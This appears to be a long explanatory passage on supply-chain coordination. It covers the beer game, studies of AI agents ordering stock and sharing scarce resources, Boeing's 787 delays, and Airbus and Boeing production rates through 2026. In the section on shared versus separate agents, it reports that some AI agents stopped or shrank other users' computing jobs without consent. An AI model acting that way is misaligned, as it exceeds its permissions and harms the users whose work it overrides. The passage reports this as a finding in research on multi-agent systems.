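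Sterman doesn't believe that purchasing managers forget what their own firms have on order. He suspects that the difficulty instead arises across an industry, where each firm knows its own orders but not its competitors'. American output from 1947 to 1987 fits this explanation. Production of materials typically deviated from its trend by about 10% and production of consumer goods by about 6%, though recessions could produce the same pattern for other reasons.

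The bullwhip effect makes a real increase in demand look like a much larger, temporary one to a supplier at the far end of the chain. If the factory in Sterman's game had built enough capacity for 32 cases a week, three-quarters of it would have stood idle once demand settled at eight. A foundry can therefore have good reason to doubt a surge in orders even when none of its customers has exaggerated.

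### AI agents in the same games

AI models do much better than people at the minimum-effort game, at least when they play with copies of themselves. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 openly available models in a version with ten players and the same two-to-one ratio of return to cost. 64% of results came close to the best joint outcome, whereas human groups of that size usually fall to the lowest effort level. But in a game where each player could gain by taking more from a common pool, only 0.5% of results came close to the best joint outcome.

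Copies of one model may coordinate well because they reason alike. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tested the stag hunt, in which players choose between a joint hunt that succeeds only if everyone joins and a safe option that doesn't depend on the others. Players from four different model families never coordinated without communication. When each could send one word, they soon settled on "stag" and began to cooperate. In another setting, where some players came from the same family, they cooperated 52% of the time without messages. A supply chain in which each firm chose its own AI system would be more like the group from four families, though the firms could send far more than one word.

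*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compares groups of models with groups of people in a task where players could not see exactly what the others had done. The models overreacted, kept switching their choices and adapted less than people did from one game to the next. In the beer game, overreaction leads to high costs.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put an AI agent in each of the beer game's four positions. The work expands on their 2025 article in Harvard Business Review, *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*. They compared the agents with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions, and ran each set-up 30 times for 25 weeks:

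| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Without special training or shared information, GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% lower. An older model, GPT-4o mini, had costs about twice as high as the students'. The 33% and 77% figures imply different average costs for the students, about 5,900 and 6,900, so the exact margin is uncertain, but it is large either way. GPT-5 mini and Qwen-3 4B are both small models from 2025.

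It is less clear how close the agents came to the best possible play. Compared with Sterman's $204, even 952 seems to leave a lot of room for improvement. But the Georgia Tech students spent about three times as much as his teams in fewer weeks, so the two games may not be comparable.

Sharing information lowered costs, but sharing more did not always lower them further. When a central agent shared current customer demand with every position, costs fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini and 7% for Qwen-3 4B. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse with this extra information than with current demand alone. A spending limit cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25% because it stopped panic orders. In a later test, the researchers set the limit at twice total customer demand, which nobody knows in advance during a real ramp.

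The agents' main failure was inconsistency. They ordered different amounts from one run to the next when demand was identical, and the differences grew over time and with distance from the customer. This happened even when customers bought four cases every week. Taking a majority vote of 100 answers for each order didn't help, which suggests that the models lacked a sound ordering policy rather than making occasional mistakes.

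Training fixed much of this, but only when the positions trained together. Long and colleagues trained one model on the experience of all four positions, then ran a copy in each with access only to local information. When they trained a separate model for each position on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They conclude that agents need feedback from the whole system. But their best version rewarded each agent for lowering its own later costs, so much of the gain may come from sharing a model rather than a goal. Sharing either would be a large step for independent companies, which would have to pool a model or their cost data with firms they bargain against.

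Results also depend on who fills the other positions. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) includes a beer game in which an AI retailer faces a jump in demand from 100 to 400 units, while fixed formulas place the orders for the wholesaler, distributor and factory. This setup tests one firm's judgement with predictable partners, so a good score is weak evidence of how four agents would react to one another.

### One shared agent or one for each user

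When several customers need the same scarce supply, someone has to decide who gets it first. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI agent acting for every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and up to five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol.

In one setting, four to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%. As teams grew from four to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times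 per run, although the runs where this happened usually scored higher.

Messages helped only if agents read them in time. When agents placed a shared order, the agent that checked out had almost always been sent the key request, but had seen it by then only 47–67% of the time. The researchers then reran failed cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46% of reruns without the block.

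Instructions and leadership can change the gap between separate agents and a single agent. In a simulated clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar by moving routine appointments. Separate Opus 5 agents succeeded 71% of the time at first and 95% after the researchers told them to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call. The single agent succeeded 84% of the time without those instructions. In the computing-budget task, groups of four and eight outperformed the single agent when given a team leader told to maximise total value, but groups of 16 did not.

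These experiments are more relevant to dividing a limited supply of castings than to increasing it. The users competed for one resource, whereas an assembler's suppliers make different parts that all have to arrive. The simulated disputes were also milder than the one between Airbus and Pratt & Whitney, because no agent had a contract to enforce or damages to claim.

### Games without construction or breakdowns

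The factory in Sterman's game can brew any quantity, so better ordering can always end a shortage within weeks. If it could brew only six cases a week while customers wanted eight, the four players' combined starting stock of 48 cases would cover the two-case weekly gap for at most 24 weeks. After that, customers would receive six cases a week however well the players ordered.

Li and colleagues' players chose their capacity but never had to wait for a furnace. In an earlier experiment by Sterman, one person made the investment decisions for a simulated economy. Players underestimated how long new capacity would take and created large cycles of boom and slump. A real capacity limit would keep a factory from brewing 32 cases a week, which might shrink the later glut, but it would lengthen the delays that players handle badly.

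The beer game also leaves out qualification, so a new batch never has to wait a year for approval. All cases are of equal quality, machines never break down, and deliveries never contain the wrong material. AI agents that order perfectly in this game have shown that they can manage stock and delays, but no one has yet tested whether they can get a second furnace running.

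## The Boeing 787, from its launch to 2026

Boeing's 787 programme involved new factories, unfamiliar materials, safety approvals and parts that did not fit, all of which those games leave out. The American aircraft maker began to design and sell the long-haul jet in January 2003 and planned to deliver the first one in May 2008. The Japanese airline All Nippon Airways received it in September 2011, 40 months late.

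### A plan to assemble an airliner in three days

Boeing wanted to develop the 787 in four years instead of the usual six, and for $6 billion instead of $10 billion, according to Sodhi and Tang (2012) in the textbook chapter *Application*. About 50 tier 1 partners would design and build whole sections of the aircraft, with the wiring and systems installed. Workers in Everett, Washington, would then join the finished sections in three days, compared with 30 days for final assembly of the older 737.

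By one measure, Boeing planned to outsource only slightly more than before. The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003) reported that outside firms already did about 64% of the work on its existing models by value, half of that on engines. Estimates for the 787 run from 65% to 70%, though they don't all measure the same thing. Sodhi and Tang, however, put the 737 at only 35–50%. The clearer change was that partners would now do the detailed design and manage their own suppliers. Vought Aircraft Industries, in South Carolina, built the rear fuselage, the Italian company Alenia the middle, and Spirit AeroSystems the nose. Kawasaki, Fuji and Mitsubishi in Japan built another fuselage section, the centre wing box and the wings.

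The partners also paid for their own development work. *Risk Sharing in Joint Product Development* (Zhao, 2016) explains that Boeing would pay them an agreed price per aircraft, and only after certification and delivery. In return, they kept the rights to their designs, which assured them that Boeing would not replace them later. Boeing believed these terms gave them enough reason to be on time, so it let them choose and control their own suppliers. Boeing also had a sales motive for sharing the work, since customers abroad bought 70% of its products and some asked for a share.

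| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| First flight | August 2007 | December 2009 |
| First delivery | May 2008 | September 2011 |
| Time from January 2003 to first delivery | 64 months | 104 months |
| Development cost | $6 billion | at least $20 billion |

Zhao's $20 billion cost figure covers every firm involved, but the $6 billion target may cover only Boeing, so the two may not be comparable. Zhao puts the overrun at $11 billion or more by the first delivery, and KNKX (2011), a public radio station, cited estimates of $12 billion to $18 billion. Boeing did not lack demand. In January 2008 it had orders for 817 of the jets from 53 airlines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing delays delivery of dreamliner jet to 2009*.

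### The roll-out of July 2007

The sections of the first aircraft reached Everett in May 2007. Vought's rear fuselage had 16% of its structure complete and none of its systems installed, Zhao reports. The nose and forward fuselage had sagged on the way because their frames and floor beams were incomplete. Mechanics found thousands of brackets, clips and wires in the crates that the partners should already have fitted, according to SCDigest's *For "Want of a Nail," and Supply Chain Outsourcing Expertise, Boeing's Dreamliner* (2007), which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. Some components came without paperwork and others with instructions in Italian.

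Boeing showed the aircraft to the public in July anyway. About 1,000 temporary fasteners helped to hold it together, and poor records slowed the mechanics who later had to replace them with proper ones. An outside observer would have counted the aircraft as finished, whereas the missing engines on Airbus's gliders were obvious.

In September, Boeing announced a delay to the first flight, and in October it announced a six-month delay to deliveries. SupplyChainBrain's *What Happened to Boeing's 787 Supply Chain?* (2007) quotes Boeing as blaming out-of-sequence work, parts shortages, and unfinished software and systems integration.

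### Why fasteners ran short

Fasteners are the bolts, rivets and similar hardware that hold an airframe together. They make up about 3% of an aircraft's cost, according to *Boeing*, Anupindi's University of Michigan teaching case on the fastener shortage. A Boeing 777 needs 2.7 million of them. The 787 needed more titanium fasteners, which resist corrosion better than other kinds when they touch carbon composites, according to MIT Technology Review's *Reinventing the Commercial Jet* (2010).

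The fastener makers had little spare capacity. SCDigest reports that aircraft suppliers had not expected orders to surge after the slump that followed September 2001, and were slow to expand. Alcoa, a leading fastener maker, quoted a lead time of 60 weeks.

Boeing's new supply chain then made the shortage worse. Each partner ordered fasteners in its own way and on its own schedule, so the manufacturers saw several unrelated sets of orders for what was really a single increase in production. They could not plan their own production sensibly. Anupindi told MIT Technology Review that the problem had become a crisis by the time Boeing knew about it.

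Zhao interprets the 60 weeks as a bargaining position, arguing that no fastener takes that long to make. But a lead time includes the wait before work begins, so a factory with a year of earlier orders might quote 60 weeks even if it could make the bolts in a day. Alcoa cited limited capacity and economies of scale, and it may also have been holding out for better terms.

Boeing eventually ordered fasteners for all its partners. This gave the makers one set of orders to plan from and gave Boeing more power over prices. Zhao complains that Boeing used that power to press for lower prices, when paying more or making a larger firm commitment would have shortened the lead time. Given how much a few months' delay cost, that criticism seems fair.

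### How the work travelled to Everett

A missing bolt delays the joint and any part that has to go on top of it. Scott Carson, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, said in October 2007 that shortages of structural pieces, fasteners and small parts had disrupted the order of work in the factory and made the delays worse. The partners shipped their sections incomplete, leaving Boeing's mechanics to finish the jobs as travelled work.

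Boeing had planned for a factory that joined finished sections, but its mechanics now had to fit them out, often without records of what the partner had already done. Many lower-tier suppliers lacked the equipment and staff to test their parts, and tier 1 partners left testing to final assembly, so faults were also found in Everett. Zhao quotes Boeing's explanation that "we underestimated how long it takes to do someone else's work".

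By early 2008 final assembly in Everett was slow enough to limit production itself, largely because suppliers had left work undone. Sections waiting there would have made Boeing's own line seem to be the cause. Seattle Weekly quoted Carson on this unfinished work, known as travelled work, that April, when Boeing delayed the first flight by another six months.

Vought's section was late partly because Vought had to build a factory first. It got the job in November 2003, and by Zhao's account it took two and a half years to build the plant, which left one year to make the first rear fuselage of its kind. Vought had no engineering department when Boeing chose it, and it had trouble attracting experienced technicians to its South Carolina site, so it used student inspectors. Vought also hired another company to coordinate its suppliers and did not tell Boeing, according to Sodhi and Tang. Boeing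 had software that was supposed to warn it of trouble among lower-tier suppliers, but some suppliers did not enter accurate or timely data.

The suppliers had complaints of their own. Some told reporters that Boeing had sent them specifications months late.

### Engineers, cash and the purchase of Vought's plant

Boeing replaced its programme manager, Mike Bair, in 2007 and set aside $2 billion to help suppliers and speed up the schedule. It sent engineers and managers to partners' factories around the world, which took them away from their own work. In 2008 it opened a centre to monitor suppliers in real time and get them to test parts before shipping them. It also paid Spirit about $125 million that year to keep Spirit's work going.

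Then Boeing began to buy out Vought, the partner in the most trouble. In June 2008 it bought Vought's share of Global Aeronautica, the joint venture with Alenia that assembled fuselage sections in South Carolina. In July 2009 it agreed to buy Vought's own 787 plant there. Design News' *What's Causing Huge Delays for the Boeing 787 Dreamliner?* (2009) notes that two years earlier a Vought manager had predicted that the programme would set the standard for bringing products to market quickly.

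Zhao credits the purchases with ending the careless mistakes, since the later delays had mostly technical causes. The project's stage could also explain the change, because by mid-2009 the first aircraft was nearly ready to fly and the problems still to come were the kind that only testing reveals.

### How much of the delay came from suppliers

Boeing announced seven major delays. Zhao's list of them, with the structural problem that MIT Technology Review adds for 2008, looks like this:

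| Announced | Delay | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | First flight, 7 months | Shortages of fasteners and other parts, unfinished sections, missing documents, flight-control software |
| January 2008 | First flight, 3 months | Unfinished work from partners |
| April 2008 | First flight, 6 months | Unfinished work from partners (Zhao); weakness in the centre wing box (MIT Technology Review) |
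| December 2008 | First flight, 6 months | Fasteners that Boeing's own workers had installed wrongly |
| June 2009 | First flight, no new date | Weakness where the wings join the body |
| August 2010 | First delivery, 3 months | Engine failure in testing, and late engines |
| December 2010 | First delivery, no new date | Electrical fire on a test aircraft |

The 787's first flight was 28 months late. Four delays of stated length account for 22 of those months, and a problem with the wing joint accounts for the other six. Flight testing then took a year longer than planned, bringing the total delay to 40 months.

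Late parts and unfinished sections clearly caused the first ten months of delay, though software problems contributed. Sources disagree on whether they also caused the six months announced in April 2008. Parts of the centre wing box, which Fuji built, had buckled in a stress test that spring, and MIT Technology Review attributes a six-month setback to the need to reinforce them. Boeing itself largely caused the December 2008 delay, because its engineers had written poor instructions for installing fasteners. Boeing workers also went on strike for two months that year, and Zhao estimates that strikes caused three months of delay in all. If the late engines of 2010 are included, suppliers' lateness explains between 10 and 19 of the 40 months of delay, or roughly a quarter to a half.

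Even that range may overstate what punctual suppliers would have saved. Announcements give the problem holding up the programme at the time, but other problems can cause delays once that one is solved. The wings would have needed reinforcing even if the bolts had arrived on time. If every section had come complete in May 2007, Boeing might just have run into the structural faults sooner.

Much of the structural trouble came from the new material. Composites, in this case layers of carbon fibre set in resin, made up half of the 787's structure, compared with 12% of the 777's. No earlier airliner had used them for whole fuselage barrels or for the wings and centre wing box. *The Boeing Supply Chain Gamble* reports that inspectors found bubbles in a prototype section as early as June 2006. Days before the planned flight in June 2009, Boeing learned that stiffening strips at the wing joint had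 come apart in testing. Its changes included adding 34 titanium fittings to each aircraft. The 787's composite parts were much larger and more heavily loaded than those on earlier Boeing jets, so it seems too quick to argue, as Zhao does, that composites were nothing new because Boeing had used them before.

The wing joint also shows how hard it is to assign a fault to one firm. Zhao lists Boeing, Fuji and Mitsubishi as jointly responsible, because partners designed the parts on each side and Boeing defined where they met. Richard Aboulafia, an industry analyst, told MIT Technology Review that he could not easily separate poor oversight by Boeing from poor work by its contractors.

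### Competing explanations

Zhao mainly argues that the contract rewarded lateness. In his example, two firms do one task each, one after the other. Firm A saves $900 by taking an extra week over its task, and firm B saves $1,200. Each week of delay to the project costs $1,600, of which A bears $750 and B bears $850. A single company doing both tasks would never take the extra week, because it would lose $1,600 to save at most $1,200. As separate firms, A gains $150 by being late and B gains $350, whatever the other does. So both are late, the project is delayed by two weeks, and A loses $600 and B $500.

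This problem is worse than the minimum-effort game because trust doesn't help here. In that game, players who trust one another do best by working hard. The 787's partners also worked in parallel, so once one section was late, another partner could be just as late without delaying the aircraft further.

The argument that partners delayed on purpose is stronger than the evidence for it. Zhao infers deliberate delay mostly from mistakes that seem too basic for experienced companies to make by accident, but Vought was not experienced at designing a fuselage. Fuji and Mitsubishi were also risk-sharing partners, yet Zhao does not name either among the firms responsible for the unfinished work, which is odd if the contract was the main cause. Several partners also lost heavily, so if they delayed to save money, they misjudged badly.

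Sodhi and Tang agree that the contract tempted partners to slow down, but they give more weight to management. They say Boeing could not see past its tier 1 suppliers, had not checked its partners' abilities closely enough and had nobody with supply-chain expertise in its original leadership team. It also changed the material, the suppliers' roles and the software all at once. SupplyChainBrain's *Building Boeing's Dreamliner* reports that Tang compared the structure to Toyota's production system, which he said Toyota had spent 50 years refining. Their account explains why Boeing found out so late better than it explains why the work itself was late. If Boeing had known in 2005 that Vought had no plant, it could have sent help or changed the schedule earlier, but Vought would still have needed to build the plant.

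Hart-Smith, a Boeing engineer, had described much of this before the 787 programme began. In an internal paper, *Out-Sourced Profits* (2001), he argued that an aircraft manufacturer has to give its suppliers quality inspectors, managers and sometimes technical help on site. Without them, he wrote, the manufacturer's performance "can never exceed the capabilities of the least proficient of the suppliers". He also expected that work would be done out of position when sections did not fit, and that a company would probably have to buy out a sole supplier that ran into problems it could not overcome, as Boeing later did with Vought.

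The paper spread quickly inside Boeing. An analyst at Deutsche Bank dismissed it as "more of a rant than anything". Boeing's executives told The Seattle Times that they could outsource large parts of the work and keep the skills that mattered. Jim Albaugh, who later ran the commercial aircraft business, conceded that Hart-Smith had been "pretty prescient", according to *More on Boeing's 787 design process* (2013), a blog post that reproduces a Seattle Times article.

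Hart-Smith's central claim was that suppliers would keep the profits while Boeing absorbed the overruns, as he said had happened to Douglas with the DC-10. He was only half right, because Boeing did absorb enormous overruns, but the risk-sharing contract also passed losses to Boeing's partners, and Spirit needed cash to keep going. He did not oppose all outsourcing, and thought it made sense for engines and for precisely made parts from specialists with machines to spare.

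*Analyzing Boeing's Supply Chain, Quality Control, and Certification Issues*, by Walvekar, Al Ahmad and colleagues (2025) at the University of Maryland and the United Arab Emirates University, examines the combined effects of outsourcing and Boeing's authority to certify some of its own work for the US regulator. A summary from their research centre, CALCE's *Lessons from Boeing's 787 Dreamliner and 737 MAX* (2026), attributes recurring defects to self-certification and light control of suppliers. It recommends closer control of critical parts and a more independent regulator. These findings are more relevant to the later quality problems than to the fastener shortage of 2007, which stricter certification would not have eased.

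Other aircraft programmes suggest that outsourcing only partly explains the 787's delays. Boeing delivered the first 777 on time in 1995. Airbus was 20 months late with its A380, even though, according to MIT Technology Review, it had never outsourced the design or manufacture of the main airframe. Kuhlmann, Reinhold and colleagues compared outsourcing at Embraer, Bombardier, Airbus and Boeing, and found results that ranged from great success to severe delay. The 787's records are good enough to trace how a bolt shortage spread from one factory to the next, but not to establish how often this happens. Because Boeing changed so much at once, they also can't show how the same jet would have fared with traditional suppliers.

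### From the first delivery to the quality pauses

An early plan called for more than 100 deliveries by the end of 2009, according to SupplyChainBrain. When All Nippon received the first aircraft in 2011, Boeing aimed to build ten a month by 2013, as Flying reported. In January 2013, regulators grounded the whole fleet of 50 aircraft over faulty batteries, a problem unrelated to late parts. Boeing still reached ten a month around the end of that year, then increased production to 12 a month in 2016 and 14 in 2019.

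Most of the original partners were still supplying the programme when production reached 14 aircraft a month. The supply chain that could not complete one aircraft in 2007 could therefore support a high rate once its factories were running and its workers had learned their jobs. This suggests that the shortages were mainly a ramp-up problem, and that dividing the aircraft among many firms did not permanently limit output.

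In 2021 and 2022 Boeing stopped delivering 787s for long periods. Sections of the fuselage did not join closely enough. Mechanics fill such gaps with thin pieces called shims, but on some aircraft the shims were the wrong size or the surfaces were not flat enough. Fly Away Simulation, a hobbyists' site, concludes that parts within their individual tolerances can still be unacceptable once assembled. Hart-Smith had made nearly the same point in 2001, when he warned that fuselage barrels need some adjustment where they meet, and that finishing each one completely at a supplier's factory prevents that adjustment.

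During these pauses, Boeing had finished aircraft that it could not deliver until it had inspected and repaired them, so more parts would not have helped. Some of the faulty joins were in the rear fuselage, which Boeing had built itself since buying the Vought plant. The purchase had given Boeing control of the unfinished work there but did not guarantee that the sections would fit.

### A second ramp

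The pauses forced Boeing to cut production sharply, and its suppliers had to shrink and then grow again. In October 2023 Boeing was moving to five aircraft a month (Boeing, 2023) and planned to reach ten in 2025 or 2026 (AviTrader, 2023). Shortages of seats and of heat exchangers, which are part of the aircraft's cooling equipment, slowed production in 2024. That October the rate was down to four a month (Boeing, 2024). It recovered to about seven a year later and eight by April 2026, still well below the programme's 2019 rate.

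Suppliers also lose money from such swings. Leonardo, the Italian group that owned Alenia under its former name, Finmeccanica, has been losing money on aircraft structures. *Hochlauf der Boeing-787-Produktion entlastet Leonardo* reported that its finance chief said in November 2026 that rising 787 output had made the problem much more manageable. A supplier that built capacity for 14 aircraft a month and then had orders for four or five has good reason to be careful when Boeing next announces a higher rate.

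Engines were the main obstacle to a higher production rate in 2026. In June, Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said that engine deliveries had fallen behind in the first quarter and that Boeing could not go to ten aircraft a month until GE Aerospace caught up, according to CAPA's *Boeing continuing to target between 90 and 100 deliveries of 787 aircraft*. He expected that to happen late in the year. Rolls-Royce also makes engines for the 787, and Boeing originally intended airlines to be able to swap one make for the other in 24 hours, but Sodhi and Tang report that a swap took 15 days. Airlines also choose an engine when they order the aircraft, so having a second maker gives Boeing only limited protection from a shortage.

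Seats limited deliveries more than they limited production. Boeing delivered six 787s in May, fewer than it was building, and Ortberg expected the number to improve as aircraft held up by their seats became ready. The target for 2026 was still 90 to 100 deliveries. Building eight aircraft a month would produce 96 a year, so Boeing could meet the target without raising the production rate, provided it could deliver what it built.

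By September Boeing had postponed the increase to ten a month until 2027, and Ortberg said that raising 737 and 787 production rates was taking somewhat longer than he had anticipated, according to CAPA's *Boeing confirms production updates for 737, 787 and 777-9*. CAPA's *Boeing books 300 commercial aircraft orders in 3Q2026* reported that the 787 was still at eight a month in late October. Boeing is also putting up a second assembly building, which it expects to complete in 2027. If GE catches up before the building is ready, Boeing's own floor space may limit the next increase.

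## Raising single-aisle jet output: engines, castings and forgings

Unlike the 787, which was a new design with new suppliers, the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737 are decades old, and most of their suppliers have made the same parts for years. Airlines have ordered far more of these jets than the two companies can build, yet output has fallen short of plan. In 2018 Airbus delivered 626 A320-family jets and Boeing delivered 580 of its 737s, a combined average of about 101 a month. In the first nine months of 2026 the combined average was 88 a month.

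### Planned and achieved rates

| Aircraft | Plan | Average deliveries a month | Main cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 | 57 a month in 2019 | 11 in 2019 | Grounding after two fatal crashes |
| 737 | About 50 a month in 2025 or 2026 | 37 in 2025, 41 in January–September 2026 | Quality problems and the regulator's cap |
| 737 | 47 a month in summer 2026 | 41 in July–September 2026 | Boeing's own wing shop |
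| A320 family | 75 a month in 2025 | 51 in 2025 | Shortages in the supply chain, including engines |
| A320 family | 75 a month in 2027, now 70–75 | 48 in January–September 2026 | Pratt & Whitney engines |

Deliveries are only a rough guide to production. Boeing delivered few 737s in 2019 because regulators had grounded the newest version, the MAX, but it kept building 42 a month for most of that year and stored them. Many of the jets it delivered over the following years came from storage, so it built fewer in those years than it delivered.

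Claims about the causes need more caution, because one shortage can hide another. If an assembler plans to build 75 aircraft a month but has engines for 55 and wings for 58, it may blame the engine maker for all 20 missing aircraft, though a full supply of engines would add only three. Outsiders can't see the wing shortage until the engines arrive.

Lowering the target to 55 would remove even the engine shortage from the record.

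### How Airbus's target of 75 slipped

In 2022 Airbus planned to build 75 A320-family jets a month in 2025. It postponed that goal to 2026 in early 2023 and to 2027 in mid-2024. Airbus (2024) repeated the 2027 date that October, and Airbus (2025) repeated it a year later. In February 2026 Airbus (2026) changed the target to between 70 and 75 a month by the end of 2027, with 75 to follow at an unstated date. It gave Pratt & Whitney's engines as the only reason.

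Deliveries of A320-family jets grew slowly, from 571 in 2023 to 602 in 2024 and 607 in 2025 (Airbus, 2026). A rate of 75 a month would mean 900 a year, almost 50% more than in 2025.

The gliders of 2025, aircraft complete except for their engines, hurt Airbus less than seemed likely at the time. CFM and Pratt were both late with engines, and Airbus had delivered only 434 aircraft of all types by the end of August, according to FlightGlobal. It delivered 359 in the last four months, when it is always busiest and many of the gliders had received their engines. CFM's delay lasted only a few months, so a stock of nearly finished aircraft was a sensible buffer. Airbus had also accumulated about 100 gliders by mid-2018, most of them waiting for Pratt engines.

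Airbus missed its original 2025 target because of a batch of faulty fuselage panels from a supplier, Sofitec. Aviation Week (2026) expected the repairs to continue through the first half of 2026.

Airbus aimed to deliver about 870 aircraft of all types in 2026. After Faury's briefing in February, ch-aviation reported that Airbus's own plants could have managed more than 900. That is plausible, and some analysts had forecast as many. But it also means that Pratt's engine shortage can explain only part of the shortfall. Airbus delivered 186 aircraft from its other families in 2025. If it delivered about 200 in 2026, a total of 900 would include 700 A320s, or 58 a month. Even a total of 950 would mean only about 62 a month. By Airbus's own account, a full supply of engines would have added a few A320s a month in 2026 and left output well below 75.

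No one can check the figure while engines are in short supply. In June, Faury himself said that Airbus was growing at a pace a maker of complex systems would struggle to sustain, according to CAPA's *Airbus CEO*. He expected the company to need time in the next decade to absorb that growth.

Airbus may also miss the lower target of 870 deliveries. It delivered 547 aircraft in the first nine months (ATC News, *Airbus reports Nine-Month 2026 results*, 2026), 74 in October (Orient Aviation, *Airbus reports 74 deliveries for October*, 2026) and 88 in November (Orban, *In November 2026, Airbus registered 23 orders and delivered 88 aircraft*, 2026), for a total of 709. It would therefore have to deliver 161 in December, compared with about 137 in the busy December that Faury recalled. Reaching 870 would narrowly beat Airbus's record of 863, set in 2019 (APA, *Airbus peilt Rekordjahr trotz schwachem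 Sommer*, 2026).

If Airbus does miss, engines will be only part of the reason. The tail fault that The Straits Times reported nearly stopped A330neo deliveries over the summer. In September, Airbus found a flaw in the fuselages of hundreds of A321neos, according to Reuters' *Airbus shares dip over quality flaw in best-selling A321neo jet* (2026). The flaw was in the coating of the stringers, the long strips that stiffen the fuselage skin. Airways' *Airbus Traces A321neo Stringer Coating Flaw to a Supplier* reported that it affected about 500 aircraft, half of them still in production. The flaw did little harm to September's deliveries. KSL's *Airbus narrows delivery gap but faces new A330 quality checks* reported as many as 72, one fewer than a year earlier.

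### Repairs and new jets compete for the same engines

Pratt's shortage began with a defect in metal powder. To make some of the discs in its PW1100G engine, part of the geared turbofan (GTF) family, Pratt compacts a fine powder of nickel alloy and forges it into shape. The discs hold the engine's blades and spin thousands of times a minute. In 2023 Pratt disclosed that powder one of its subsidiaries had made over several years contained impurities that could start cracks. A disc that bursts can tear through the engine casing and into the aircraft. Airlines therefore had to remove engines early for inspection, and many engines needed new discs.

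Runway Girl Network reports that the problem grounded hundreds of aircraft and delayed new engines. Engines of this type were also wearing out sooner than airlines had hoped, so more of them went to repair shops.

A repair shop competes with Airbus for parts because a worn engine may need the same discs and blades as a new one. Airlines also compete with Airbus for whole engines, since they want spares while their own are being repaired, and Pratt can supply those from the production line. Faury said at the February briefing that Pratt lacked both parts and repair capacity, according to Residual Research's *Airbus FY2025 Annual Press Conference Transcript*. These shortages need different remedies. More repair shops would return grounded jets to service sooner and reduce demand for spare engines, but they would also use up scarce parts faster.

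Pratt has a reasonable case for putting repairs first. If it has two finished engines, it can send both to Airbus to complete one new jet, or send them to airlines with two grounded jets that each lack one engine. The second choice puts twice as many aircraft in the air. It also suits Pratt, which compensates airlines for grounded jets and earns money for decades from maintaining its engines. Airbus gets nothing from it, because customers pay most of an aircraft's price on delivery. Faury answered that Pratt should have expanded enough to supply both Airbus and the airlines.

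The two companies also described their agreement differently. Faury told reporters that Pratt had accepted Airbus's orders for 2026 and then withdrawn from them, and that Airbus had started the contract's dispute process. Shortly before, according to Aviation Week, Rick Deurloo, Pratt's president of commercial engines, had said the companies were still working to firm up deliveries and would reach agreement "like every year". Pratt broke a commitment if Faury is right, but if Deurloo is right, the numbers were still open, much like the soft orders that the chip maker gave its equipment suppliers. The contract is confidential, so outsiders can't tell which account is correct.

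Hopes for a quick recovery faded during 2026. In February, Faury expected Pratt's deliveries in 2027 to be closer to Airbus's original plan. In June, he said that Pratt had still given no certainty about 2027, according to AirInsight. By July, he expected deliveries to normalize in 2028, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus Expects Pratt & Whitney Deliveries To 'Normalize' In 2028*. In October, he said both engine makers were on schedule but that engines would still limit output in 2027, according to *Airbus will 2027 keine A320neo-"Glider" bauen*. This can happen when a supplier has promised less than the assembler wanted.

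Gliders make less sense when a shortage lasts for years. In February, Faury thought Airbus might have to park some during 2026, but he later ruled them out for 2027.

The shortage also hurts suppliers that have kept up with the planned increase. Faury said Airbus had to take care of them, which complicated decisions about how much stock to hold. A supplier that hired people and bought machines for 75 aircraft a month now has too little work, unless Airbus buys parts it can't yet use. Airbus had a negative free cash flow of about €1.3 billion in the first nine months of the year, partly because inventories rose. Some of that stock was for the usual year-end rush.

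### Why CFM could not fill the gap

An airline chooses its engine when it orders an A320neo, and Airbus can't simply fit a CFM Leap to a jet built for a Pratt engine. Airbus could build jets sooner for airlines that chose CFM, but CFM would have to supply more engines.

CFM had already agreed to one increase for 2026 and declined to go further. It also had to support its engines already in service, FlightGlobal reported, although Faury thought it might offer a few more engines in 2027. Residual Research, an investment-research site, notes that Safran's Leap output grew by 28% in 2025 and that its new Leap assembly line in Morocco won't open until 2028.

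Despite the 28% growth, A320 deliveries rose by less than 1% that year. Boeing's recovery is probably part of the reason. CFM is the only engine supplier for the 737 MAX, and Boeing delivered 447 737s in 2025, up from 265 in 2024. Each needs two Leaps, though some of those aircraft had been in storage with their engines already fitted. The 737 and A320 use different versions of the Leap, but the two versions share many parts suppliers. A recovery at one assembler can therefore make it harder for the other to raise output.

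### Boeing: the cap, the fuselages and the wing shop

Boeing's production cap resulted from a mistake during travelled work. Spirit AeroSystems built 737 fuselages in Wichita, Kansas, and sent them by rail to Boeing's factory in Renton, near Seattle. In 2023 one fuselage arrived with damaged rivets. To reach them, workers in Renton opened a door plug, the panel that fills an unused emergency exit, and closed it without refitting the four bolts that hold it in place. The panel blew out over Oregon on 5 January 2024.

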